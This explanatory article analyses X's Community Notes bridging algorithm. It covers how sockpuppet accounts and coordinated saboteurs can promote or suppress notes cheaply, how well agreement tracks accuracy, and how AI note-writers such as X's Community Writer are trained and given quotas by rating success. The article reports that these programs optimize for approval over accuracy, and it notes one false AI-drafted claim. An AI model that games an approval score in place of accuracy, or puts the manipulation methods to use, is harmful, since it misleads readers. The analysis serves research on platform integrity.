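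Under this definition, an agreement score is a proxy for bridging. Two camps may agree that a video of a bombing is two years old without understanding each other any better. A platform would have to study its readers as well as the ratings to learn whether its notes were bridging in Ovadya and Thorburn's sense.

### What the viewpoint dimension captures

In the United States, the viewpoint the algorithm learns largely reflects party politics. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) fitted the model to 133 million ratings. About 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had viewpoints on one side of zero, and about 95% of those on Democrats' posts were on the other.

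To test this elsewhere, they estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament each account followed. They then checked whether a poster's position on the country's main political divide predicted which side of zero the notes on their posts would fall. Given one note from each side, the posters' positions ordered the two notes correctly 81% of the time on average over 13 countries, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure ranged from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland.

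"Cross-partisan" is a loose description, because the helpfulness score rewards agreement across whatever division best explains the ratings, and that division isn't always mainly between left and right. In Japan and Brazil, the learned viewpoint also reflected attitudes toward elites and institutions, so agreement between the two sides there is partly agreement between people who trust the establishment and people who don't.

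A single number for each rater can't represent two such divisions separately. Wojcik and colleagues used one dimension because they had only about 124,000 usable ratings and a second dimension hardly improved the predictions. They expected to add more as the data grew. X still uses one, though Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a two-dimensional model to 213 million ratings.

They also tested how well models with different numbers of dimensions predicted ratings left out of the fitting, using a later and smaller set of data:

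| Viewpoint dimensions | Prediction error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

Adding a second dimension improves the model about a quarter as much as the first does, and a third adds almost nothing. In the two-dimensional model, notes about immigration and elections mostly divide raters along a left-right axis. Notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine are also far from zero on the other axis, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions.

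That interpretation is plausible but uncertain. The researchers estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine. The second dimension improved these predictions more than the first did, so it reflects something about the raters and not just a note's subject. But it was only weakly correlated (0.26) with the axis the researchers had labelled institutional trust.

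If the trust axis is labeled correctly, a note can have support from both parties and still not be shown. For example, Democrats and Republicans who trust health agencies might find a note about vaccines helpful, while members of both parties who distrust the agencies do not. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters along the left-right axis. X had shown 71.5% of the fifth of these notes closest to neutral on the trust axis and 11.7% of the fifth furthest from it.

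Adding the second dimension to X's model wouldn't get these notes published, because their helpfulness scores are low in both versions. Some may be worse notes. But the one-dimensional model doesn't capture the support they get from people at one end of the trust axis. X could use that information to make its present rule stricter, by requiring agreement across both divides, or more permissive, by accepting agreement across either.

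The pattern of disagreement can also change once raters know that agreement counts. When Twitter introduced bridging, a banner told contributors that it had dropped the majority rule. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after. Contributors' viewpoints became less sharply split into two camps, even among people active in both periods. The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, but these interactions aligned less closely with the divide between the camps.

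Contributors may have begun to judge notes more fairly. They may also have learned to predict how others would rate them, since newcomers earn the right to write notes by rating existing ones in line with the status those notes eventually reach. Bertani and colleagues suggest that this rule could explain the extra negative ratings, because pointing out a flaw takes less work than checking a note's sources. The number of contributors was also growing, and no comparison group kept the old rule. The weaker split in the ratings is therefore poor evidence that contributors' own opinions moved closer together.

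## How agreement scores are manipulated and defended

Community Notes infers a rater's viewpoint only from their past ratings, so a person who controls several accounts can make them appear to hold different viewpoints. Some accounts could rate notes as a typical left-wing rater would, and others as a typical right-wing rater would. If they all then rate the same note helpful, the algorithm counts this as agreement between people who usually disagree.

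This is adversarial Goodhart, and it doesn't depend on a bug in X's code. Bridging protects against cruder attacks, since even a thousand accounts with identical records add little to a note's helpfulness score, but a handful of accounts with varied records can add much more.

### Fewer than ten ratings

Selvam and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus. They simulated the attack on a copy of X's notes and ratings from January 2025. They added 100 invented accounts, assigned each a viewpoint, and had it rate 100 existing notes roughly as a person with that viewpoint would. The algorithm then placed these accounts at viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4, while real raters range from about −1 to 1.

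The researchers also calculated how many extra ratings each note would need to reach the helpfulness score of 0.40 at which X shows it. They considered only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. The table gives the share of notes for which fewer than ten ratings would be enough:

| Notes with a helpfulness score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
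|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (every note short of the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main figure, 10.7% of below-median notes, assumes accounts with more extreme viewpoints than the simulated ones reached, so 7% is the better estimate of what the simulated accounts could have done. No note with a score low enough to count as "not helpful" could be lifted with so few ratings. The easiest notes to lift were just below the threshold and already had a fair amount of real agreement, although a note with a score of 0.35 can still be false.

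Selvam and colleagues estimated the cost of lifting one note as follows:

cost = software + (ratings needed × accounts needed per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings needed × cost of casting a rating)

With ten ratings, this comes to $0 + (10 × 1 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30.50. The software, which predicts how the algorithm will score a note, costs almost nothing to build because X publishes its code and data. Raters must verify a phone number, and $3 is the monthly price of a cheap prepaid plan. Five cents pays for ten seconds' work at California's minimum wage. Indicator has reported that AI programs now write a large share of the notes, but X doesn't give programs comparable access for submitting ratings, so the researchers assumed a person would cast them.

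The estimate leaves out the work of building the accounts' records. At five cents a rating, 100 ratings from each of ten accounts would cost another $50. Each account must also be six months old before it can rate. But an attacker could spread these costs by using the same accounts on many notes, until one of X's other safeguards caught the group. The $30 is best read as a rough figure for the core algorithm alone, but even a few hundred dollars would be little for a political campaign.

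### How a "not helpful" rating can raise a score

The same analysis found that rating a note "not helpful" can increase its helpfulness score. The straight-line version of the algorithm shows why, because the helpfulness score is the line's intercept, which is its height at a viewpoint of zero.

Suppose ten people have rated a note, five at a viewpoint of −0.6 and five at −0.4, and three people in each group called it helpful. The best-fitting line is flat at 0.6. An eleventh rater, at −1, then gives a verdict:

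| Verdict of the rater at −1 | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0.60 |
| Not helpful | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Helpful | −0.56 | 0.33 |

Everyone who has rated this note is on the negative side, so the intercept is an extrapolation. If the most extreme rater dislikes the note while more moderate people on the same side like it, the fitted line rises toward the other side, predicting that people there would like the note even more. Approval from the extreme rater tilts the line the other way and makes the note look partisan.

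The algorithm's penalties on large numbers reduce this effect but don't remove it. If the penalties apply once per rating, the "not helpful" rating raises the intercept from 0.29 to 0.41. The effect occurs only when the existing raters are close together on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side, which is rare. X could also prevent most of the harm by not showing notes that lack approval from the other side.

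### Blocking a note

An attacker can hide a correction just by making one camp look hostile to it. Suppose 80% of each camp finds a note helpful. Its intercept, the average of the two approval rates, is 0.8. If approval in one camp drops to 20%, the intercept falls to 0.5. The attacker may really belong to that camp, whereas promoting a partisan note requires approval that appears to come from the camp that rejects it.

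In practice, blocking a good note is also harder to reverse than getting a bad one displayed. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that the number of ratings a note receives rises by about 39% as soon as X displays it. Many more people can therefore vote down a bad note that attackers get displayed, whereas a good note they get hidden is likely to have fewer defenders because it loses that audience.

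The ten-rating result ignores this correction. Selvam and colleagues used a fixed set of ratings to which only the attacker added, so they may have underestimated how many ratings it takes to keep a bad note on display. They ran the same calculation for taking notes down and found that many displayed notes would disappear after a handful of hostile ratings each. X makes this slightly harder by requiring a displayed note, in some cases, to fall below 0.39 rather than 0.40 before it disappears. Attackers can also exploit a rule that raises the required score to 0.5 when many raters complain about, for example, a note's sources, because X can't easily tell whether those complaints are sincere.

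### Simulated saboteurs

Nobody knows which real notes deserve to appear, so it is hard to measure how many good ones saboteurs suppress. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, therefore simulated both the notes and the raters. They assigned each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and viewpoint, had 10,750 raters judge them, and ran X's published algorithm on the resulting 1.8 million ratings. They matched the number of ratings per note and per rater to X's real data.

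Some raters were saboteurs, who rated honestly unless a note was good enough to appear, and then tended to call it unhelpful. Indiscriminate saboteurs did this to every good note. When they made up about 12% of raters, X's algorithm showed only unhelpful notes. Coordinated saboteurs attacked only good notes that leaned one way. They had to make up about 20% of raters to cut the share of targeted notes that appeared from around 20% to around 1%, but they hardly affected other notes.

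Coordinated sabotage took fewer people when honest raters were polarized or chose which notes to rate by viewpoint. Saboteurs had to make up 5% to 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the good notes they targeted, depending on how polarized the honest raters were and how they chose notes.

X's filter for unreliable raters did not prevent this. The filter checks raters' early ratings against the algorithm's verdicts. It caught nearly all indiscriminate saboteurs when they were few, but once they reached about 12%, they changed those verdicts, so their ratings began to look reliable. When saboteurs coordinated, most of the raters the filter removed were honest.

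Even without saboteurs, the algorithm failed to show 30 to 40% of the helpful notes in the baseline simulation. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%, which suggests that a shortage of ratings causes much of the problem.

The percentages are shares of all raters, so they describe a large movement more than a small conspiracy. X's data from June 2025 contained about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be some 58,000 people. But the simulation scattered its saboteurs at random over the notes, and a real group can concentrate on a few. On a note with 25 ratings, five people would supply a fifth of them. Truong and colleagues did not test that kind of attack. Nobody in their simulation reacted to seeing a note on display, either, and it covered the core algorithm and the rater filter but not X's newer checks for coordination.

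### Five accounts in the British election

The news site Indicator has documented a coordinated attempt to manipulate Community Notes for political ends, possibly the first on record. During the 2024 British election, five accounts tried to keep corrections off 84 posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and others connected with the Conservative Party. They wrote notes saying that the posts needed no correction, sometimes in identical words, and voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election.

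The matching texts and votes are good evidence that the accounts worked together, but they don't show who ran them. One person could have controlled all five, or several supporters could have organised themselves. Indicator reported nothing that ties the accounts to the party. The Conservative and Labour press offices and X did not answer Indicator's questions before publication. Some of the group's objections to the notes were also correct.

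It is less clear whether the campaign worked. Indicator wrote that it "appears" to have led more notes than usual to disappear, but notes often disappear without any known campaign. In Chuai and colleagues' data, which run from late 2022 to mid-2024, 30.2% of the 43,782 displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Notes on political posts and on posts by verified accounts with many followers lost it more often, and a prime minister's posts fit both categories. The right comparison is therefore with notes on other party leaders' posts, not the average note.

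Displayed notes in those data received an average of about 183 ratings, so five votes were under 3% of the total. Those votes could still have determined whether a note stayed displayed if it was close to the threshold or had few ratings. Because X publishes its algorithm and the ratings, researchers can test this by rerunning the algorithm without the five accounts and counting the notes that would have stayed displayed.

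Chuai and colleagues ran a test of this kind on displayed notes in general. They identified raters who usually disagreed with a note's writer and removed the ratings these people gave after the note appeared. Helpfulness scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared, and the researchers attribute much of the disappearance to polarized or strategic rating. But removing ratings from a note's likely critics would tend to raise its score even if their criticism was fair, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordination with their data.

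Organisers sometimes leave clearer evidence of their intentions. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes Shadow of Ezra, a channel on the messaging app Telegram with more than 160,000 subscribers. Its account on X had claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note disputing this reached helpful status in about three hours. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day the note disappeared. The Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another. The number of subscribers who responded to the appeal about the Kennedy note is not documented, and the note might have disappeared anyway.

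### X's defences

X adds several checks to the core algorithm. Each can protect readers from a manipulated note, but most do so by making it harder or slower for any note to appear:

| Defence | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of correlated raters | Discards ratings from accounts that vote together suspiciously often, or recalculates the score without them | Honest people who often agree may lose influence |
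| Check on the most active raters | Recalculates the score without the busiest 0.1% of raters, and holds back notes that then score too low | Notes that rely on the keenest volunteers wait longer |
| Minimum support from both sides | Requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of zero | Good notes with few raters may never appear |
| Waiting period | Holds every note for at least 30 minutes, and for up to 180 if a model predicts that it will lose its status | Corrections arrive later |
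| Comparison with solicited ratings | Recalculates the score using only ratings that X asked contributors to give | Enough people have to answer the requests |

Detecting correlated raters works better against accounts that attack many notes together than against a group that attacks once, because each attack makes the pattern more visible. In May 2025 X extended detection to coordination between note writers and raters, according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). In its announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, X said that the algorithm "automatically prevents those ratings from contributing to notes achieving helpful status". That wording covers ratings that promote a note but doesn't mention ratings that push one out of sight, though discarding a group's ratings altogether would help against both.

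Requiring minimum support from both sides stops an openly partisan group, but it does little against disguised accounts, which are already on both sides. Selvam and colleagues estimate that the requirement adds only a few ratings to the number an attacker needs.

The waiting period lets more people rate a note before it appears. The model that decides which notes to delay uses a burst of ratings as one warning sign. According to documentation that X updated in March 2025, the model may delay up to 60% of the notes that go on to keep their helpful status, so many good notes wait to stop some bad ones. The three-hour wait is short compared with the 26 hours that published notes take on average to appear, a figure Truong and colleagues cite, but it matters most for notes that would otherwise have appeared quickly, because a post gets much of its attention early. X, which says that "People want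 notes fast," has also been experimenting with early previews of promising notes.

Secrecy would be another defence. X publishes its ratings after 48 hours, which prevents attackers from following the score live but still lets them study the algorithm. If X withheld the data, attackers would have to guess more, but outsiders would be unable to find groups like the five British accounts, and Selvam, Truong and their colleagues would have had much less data for their simulations.

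### Asking people to rate

The cost formula helps explain why Selvam and colleagues favour the comparison with solicited ratings. Accounts make up $30 of the $30.50, so a defence has to make an attacker use more accounts or pay more for each. Stricter identity checks would raise the price of an account, but they would also exclude some honest contributors. Puzzles that block automated voting would raise only the remaining 50 cents. A higher threshold would require more ratings from both attackers and honest raters. The researchers also considered giving each rater more than one viewpoint dimension, but feared that the algorithm would then count agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or tone.

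Selecting raters at random increases the number of accounts an attacker needs for each rating. If only 1% of eligible raters can rate a given note, an attacker needs about 100 accounts to get one of them selected. Ten ratings then require about 1,000 accounts, which raises the cost from $30 to roughly $3,000. Honest contributors are unaffected, since they don't care which notes they are asked to rate. Facebook relied on the same protection in its trust survey, choosing users at random and letting nobody volunteer.

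X uses a milder version so that it doesn't lose ratings. Anyone can still rate any note, but X also asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need help, and calculates a separate score from their ratings. If this score is much lower than the one based on all ratings, X does not show the note.

The hundredfold increase comes from the formula, and Selvam and colleagues report no measurements of how the deployed version has performed against real attacks. The increase may be smaller in practice because contributors choose whether to answer. If attackers answer every request and most other people ignore theirs, attackers will supply a larger share of the solicited ratings than they would in a random sample. Clemm saw the same weakness in Facebook's survey. The second score will also be unreliable for a note with few solicited ratings.

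X uses the comparison only to stop notes from appearing, so it doesn't help a good note that a group has voted down. In principle, X could also use it in the other direction. If people whom X had asked to rate a hidden note liked it much more than those who had sought it out, X could show the note while it gathered more ratings. That would make sabotage harder, but it would also let a note appear despite sincere objections from people who had sought it out. Indicator has observed that the power to block a label creates "a juicy incentive for counter partisan brigading", and X can't remove that incentive without weakening the veto that makes each camp's approval count.

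## When agreement and accuracy come apart

Even when every rater is honest, the helpfulness score shows only that people who usually disagree approve of the same note. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the note is true. The argument for relying on the score is that this kind of approval is good evidence of truth.

### Why agreement between opponents is evidence

People are more likely to miss a mistake in a note they welcome. Supporters of one party may accept a false correction of a rival's post, while the rival's supporters check it. The rival's supporters are just as careless with notes they welcome. A false note that suits one side therefore has trouble winning approval from both.

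In this invented example, half of all notes suit the left and half suit the right. Half of all notes are accurate. Raters approve 95% of the accurate notes that suit their side and 65% of those that don't. For inaccurate notes, the rates are 50% and 10%. Apart from the effect of politics, each rater's mistakes are independent of the others'.

| Who approves the note | Share of accurate notes approved | Share of inaccurate notes approved | Chance that an approved note is accurate |
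|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Two raters from the same side | 66% | 13% | 84% |
| One rater from each side | 62% | 5% | 93% |

A second opinion on a note is worth more if it comes from the other side, and requiring one excludes few accurate notes. Some experimental evidence supports this. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites work by Martel and colleagues, who concluded that small, diverse groups identify misinformation about as precisely as professional fact-checkers.

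The argument fails when both sides make the same mistake. Suppose one inaccurate note in ten repeats something that both sides wrongly believe, and each side approves 80% of those notes. The chance that a note approved by both sides is accurate then drops from 93% to 85%, about the same as for a note approved by two raters from the same side. Asking more people would not help much, because most of them share the false belief.

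People who usually disagree can make the same mistake when they rely on the same source. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found that notes on health, science and scams are especially likely to cite professional fact-checks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, found that in American data, 21.3% of notes citing fact-checks reached helpful status, compared with 15.2% of all notes. When both sides defer to the same article, their agreement is only as reliable as the article. Deferring usually helps, since professional fact-checkers are mostly right, but it means the two sides' approvals are not independent.

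Andreou and Sirivianos also cite Alimohammadi and colleagues, who argue that moderation by consensus pushes minority raters toward the majority's view. This would make the approvals even less independent.

The argument also fails when one side rejects a true statement. Suppose raters approve only 10% of the accurate notes that don't suit them, instead of 65%. Fewer than 10% of accurate notes then get approval from both sides. The notes that pass are also less reliable, with a 66% chance of being accurate. If raters reject accurate and inaccurate notes at the same rate, their approval gives no information about accuracy. On such a subject, requiring their approval hides most true notes without making the rest more trustworthy.

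### How accurate the displayed notes are

In the most favourable audit, Matthew Allen and colleagues found in 2024 that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own Community Notes team, reports this result.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives a less favourable picture of health notes. It used a language model to assess notes that people had rated helpful, and the model classified 11.7% as failing on relevance and 14.0% on correctness. Two human experts then reviewed 89 of the notes classified as relevant but incorrect. They found claims that the cited source didn't support, misread sources, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

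The two results conflict less than they seem to. A note can be true even if its link doesn't support it, so a judge who checks the link will fail more notes than one who checks only the claim. The audits also used different judges, one of them a language model, which makes mistakes of its own. Both audits covered health, where good sources are plentiful, and neither measured how accurate displayed notes about politics are.

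Displayed notes change what people share. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Isaac Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. In another, Yuwei Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and increase by 103% the odds that the author deletes the post. Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues found that people trust a fact-check that explains what is wrong with the particular post more than a generic warning.

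These effects probably don't depend on the note being right, since a convincing false note would presumably also discourage reposts. The results are therefore better evidence of how much harm an error could do than of how rare errors are. The benefits also arrive late. In early 2025, half of the notes that reached helpful status did so more than 15 hours after the post went up.

### Posts without a note

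Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, checked notes against a different source of verdicts, X's chatbot Grok. Users who doubt a post often reply to it by asking Grok whether it is true. Wack and Warren randomly sampled these requests from January and February 2026 and looked up the notes on the posts. Grok had called 19,042 of the posts either true or false, and it called 51.4% of those true. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and on 1.6% of those it judged true.

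By Bayes' rule, a displayed note raises the chance that Grok judged the post false from 49% to about 80%. The absence of a note lowers it only to 47%, so a missing note is very little evidence about the post. Readers may still take it as a sign of accuracy. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labelling some false headlines made people think the unlabelled ones were more accurate.

Grok is a rough standard. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren describe, it agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, though the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. Some notes on posts Grok rated true may therefore be right, and others may add context to posts that are literally accurate.

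Agreement can't help a true post that people doubt, either, because X never displays notes that confirm a post. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes in the sample. X stopped giving these notes a status in March 2022 because raters often objected that the post didn't need a note, but it resumed later that year.

### Sixty notes and no correction

Some accurate notes fail despite having plenty of ratings. Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours in several American elections, documented a case in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026). After the primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that a batch of 24,000 new votes contained none for Spencer Pratt, the main conservative candidate.

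The claim came from a screenshot. A spokesperson explained to PolitiFact that the Associated Press's automated system had picked up the county's results for one group of candidates a minute before those for the group that included Pratt. Over the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. The federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, who served in a Republican administration, also said the claim was false.

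DiResta found 29 posts making the claim, with about 25 million views in total and 60 notes between them. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the claim and eight defended it. X displayed none of the 60. A tracking tool classified nearly all of them as deadlocked rather than as having too few ratings.

The rule kept the eight false notes off the posts, but it also kept off the 51 accurate ones, even though public records could settle the question. DiResta concludes that disagreement along party lines can block a basic fact-check. Her count doesn't include each rater's reasons, so some may have objected to wording or sources. Such objections are unlikely to explain why all 51 were kept off, since the note writers cited several different sources.

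In October DiResta returned to the problem in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), after building a program that drafts notes about election rumours. The program looks for evidence, and several language models check one another's drafts before she approves a submission. Official websites often block automated visitors, so the program has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same facts. A neutrally worded note with good evidence may still fail to get raters to agree. DiResta still supports the consensus requirement in principle, because corrections from other users can reach people who distrust official corrections.

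Nobody has measured what share of all accurate notes go unseen. The closest large-scale evidence is the share of American notes that reached helpful status on each subject, from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti:

| Subject of the note | Reached helpful status |
|---|---|
| Scams, fraud and impersonation | 39.0% |
| Russia's war in Ukraine | 11.7% |
| Presidential candidates and parties | 6.0% |
| Israel and Palestine | 5.5% |

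These figures include bad notes as well as good ones, so the low rate for political notes may partly reflect lower quality. But for quality alone to explain the gap, notes about scams would have to be good more than six times as often as notes about candidates. The Los Angeles case suggests that partisan rejection explains at least some of the gap.

### Agreement without a fact-check

Raters from both sides can also approve a note that doesn't correct anything. On Election Day 2024, Indicator sampled posts on X with proposed notes. Only 29% of the posts that made a checkable claim had a note rated helpful, and a third of the helpful notes were on posts that made no such claim. The sample contained 24 helpful notes, so these figures are imprecise.

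In a much larger review, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the first national vote since the company ended its American fact-checking programme. He used a language model to sort the notes and found that 1,669 were about American politics. He checked 5% of the model's classifications by hand and agreed with 90% of those.

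Some of the political notes debunked claims by politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. But many notes offered opinions or unnecessary context. Rewarding agreement predictably leads to such notes, because a writer can avoid a partisan dispute by not contradicting anyone.

Mantzarlis could study only the notes that Meta displayed, because the company publishes the ones displayed in the previous 24 hours but not the rejected notes or the ratings. Nobody outside Meta can therefore repeat DiResta's count of accurate notes that were rejected.

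### Programs that write notes

Human contributors write notes for many reasons, and few study the algorithm that scores them. Since September 2025, X has also let people connect AI programs that write notes. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but a program can draft thousands of notes, learn which ones succeed and adjust, so it can optimize the score far more systematically than a human contributor can.

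For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one such program and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that users had flagged, one language model searched for evidence, and a second decided whether to write a note. The second model declined to write one for 29.0% of posts because they didn't seem misleading and for 6.9% for lack of evidence. The program published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

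AI notes received higher average ratings from left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters. To see how the advantage changed with politics, Li and Bakker fitted a curve to the ratings, which run from 0 to 1:

advantage of AI notes = 0.104 − 0.087 × viewpoint − 0.190 × viewpoint²

| Rater's viewpoint | Estimated advantage |
|---|---|
| −1 (far left) | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | +0.10 |
| 0 | +0.10 |
| +0.5 | +0.01 |
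| +1 (far right) | −0.17 |

The values at the ends depend heavily on the shape of the curve, but a simpler version with three groups gives almost the same pattern. In that version, the AI notes have an advantage of about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and 0.01 among right-leaning ones, so most of their extra approval came from the centre and left.

The AI notes had a lower actual success rate than human notes, 13% against 18%. X shows posts to AI writers only after enough users have flagged them, so the AI notes usually came late and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18.

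Li and Bakker did not check the notes' accuracy independently of the ratings. The closest measure is a factual-reporting score for the outlets cited, which averaged 3.48 for AI notes and 3.21 for human notes on a scale from 0 to 5. Better sources make accurate notes more likely, but a writer can misread a good source, as the experts in *Beyond the Crowd* found.

The reasons raters gave help explain the advantage. Among raters who criticized a note, 15% called an AI note argumentative or biased, compared with 22% for human notes. But they were about equally likely to call either kind incorrect (24% for AI notes and 23% for human notes). They were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the note treated a joke as a serious claim. The similar rates for incorrectness don't mean that AI notes contained as many errors, because AI notes attracted fewer criticisms overall.

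### X's own writer

X runs the largest AI writer itself. Miller and colleagues describe how this program, the Community Writer, uses ratings at nearly every stage:

1. A model trained on past outcomes predicts which posts will end up with a helpful note, and the program skips many of the others.
2. Two versions of Grok draft notes. X has trained one of them on what raters previously found helpful.
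3. Several filters reject weak drafts. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, and another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.
4. After submission, another model reads the incoming ratings every minute. If the note seems unlikely to succeed, the program deletes it, sometimes after only three ratings.

X also lets AI writers with higher hit rates write more notes. The hit rate is the number of a writer's notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, all divided by its total number of notes. A writer with a 10% hit rate can write 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can write 500. The helpfulness score is therefore now an optimization target for the program's training, filters and quota.

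Some steps concern evidence. Grok can decline to write if it can't find good sources, and one filter checks whether a cited page contains the image or video in question. But the models trained on ratings learn to predict approval, so the program may delete an accurate note about an election if the note divides its first few raters.

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of ratings. The number of notes displayed per day, from all writers, rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and late September 2026. Miller and colleagues attribute part of this increase to AI writers, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on X may also have contributed. Still, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human note, so many of the AI notes probably added to the total rather than replacing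 human notes.

Miller and colleagues measure the new notes' quality by their ratings. As evidence of accuracy, they cite the 97% accuracy rate that Allen and colleagues found in an audit. That audit was published more than a year before AI writers arrived, so it can't show whether ratings still track accuracy now that programs optimize for them.

### A higher success rate

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, compared 31,464 AI notes with 392,451 human ones written between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes. Part of the difference arises because the institute counted human notes that confirm a post, which AI writers can't submit. These made up about 18% of the human notes, and without them the human rate would be about 10.9%.

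X also displayed a larger share of AI notes on politics, 15.8% compared with 5.7% of human notes. The institute takes this as a sign that AI can extend corrections to contested subjects. That may be right, since neutral wording could make the same correction easier for both sides to accept. But the institute didn't compare AI and human notes on the same posts, and the AI writers may have written about less divisive political posts.

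The institute's main measure of quality is the share of notes that succeed among those that get a final verdict, which is 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for humans. This measure leaves out notes that the algorithm holds back because their support is one-sided, so it would exclude all 50 deadlocked notes about Pratt's votes.

Ratings screen out some false notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes AI notes that did not seem to account for Donald Trump's return to the presidency, and raters kept them from appearing. But a rejected note can still do harm. One AI draft wrongly claimed that a video of an October 2025 protest in Boston was from 2017. X never showed the note publicly, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim.

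### Notes that people and AI write together

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes. Grok drafts these notes, and contributors improve them by rating them and suggesting changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions written by early May. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period.

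A shortage of raters explains much of this. The median collaborative note had five raters, while AI notes had 12 and human notes 23. Each new version starts without ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version returned to rate the second. Those who took part also tended to have more polarized viewpoints than other raters, which makes agreement harder.

Feedback raised the helpfulness score. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were followed by some of the largest gains, as one would expect if people were correcting errors. But suggestions with a link or another way to check them were followed by no larger gains than the rest. That analysis covered only 285 revisions, and De and colleagues didn't check whether the later versions were more accurate.

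In the Los Angeles case, a collaborative note first supported the false rumour. The tool confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed, but did not check why the sites had displayed it. Later versions corrected the mistake, but no version reached agreement.

### A few writers and one source

By September 2026, six accounts that use X's Community Writer produced more than 90% of AI notes and 55% of all notes rated helpful, according to *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd* (DiResta, Mantzarlis and Silverman, 2026). About 9% of their notes succeed, counting deleted ones, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI writers and lower than the rate for some prolific humans. Their main advantage is scale. In June they drafted about 240,000 notes, of which about 3,600 ended up rated helpful. An outsider would have to pay for the access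 to Grok and to X's posts that X's engineers get for free.

When thousands of people write notes, one person's mistaken belief affects only a few notes, but a mistake built into Grok can affect thousands. Raters of both parties may catch it, but some of them probably check notes by asking Grok. The writer and the raters on both sides then have the same source, so its errors can pass any test based on agreement between the parties.

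Nobody has measured how many raters do this. Some human-written notes cite Grok as their source, so at least some people treat it as an authority. In the Los Angeles case, Grok at first called the supposed zero result anomalous and rejected the claim only after corrections had circulated. Raters who relied on it in the first hours would have been left uncertain, whatever their politics.

### What the score measures now

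The helpfulness score mainly measures acceptability. Accuracy affects it to the extent that raters check claims or trust accurate sources. This seems to work well for vaccines and scams but poorly for disputed elections. The low rate of notes on posts that Grok judged true also suggests that the score is still somewhat related to accuracy.

The number of notes displayed also depends on which posts a writer chooses. At the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found, a writer who split their notes equally between scams and party politics would have 22.5% of them displayed. If four-fifths of the notes were about scams, the share would rise to 32.4%, even though no individual note had improved.

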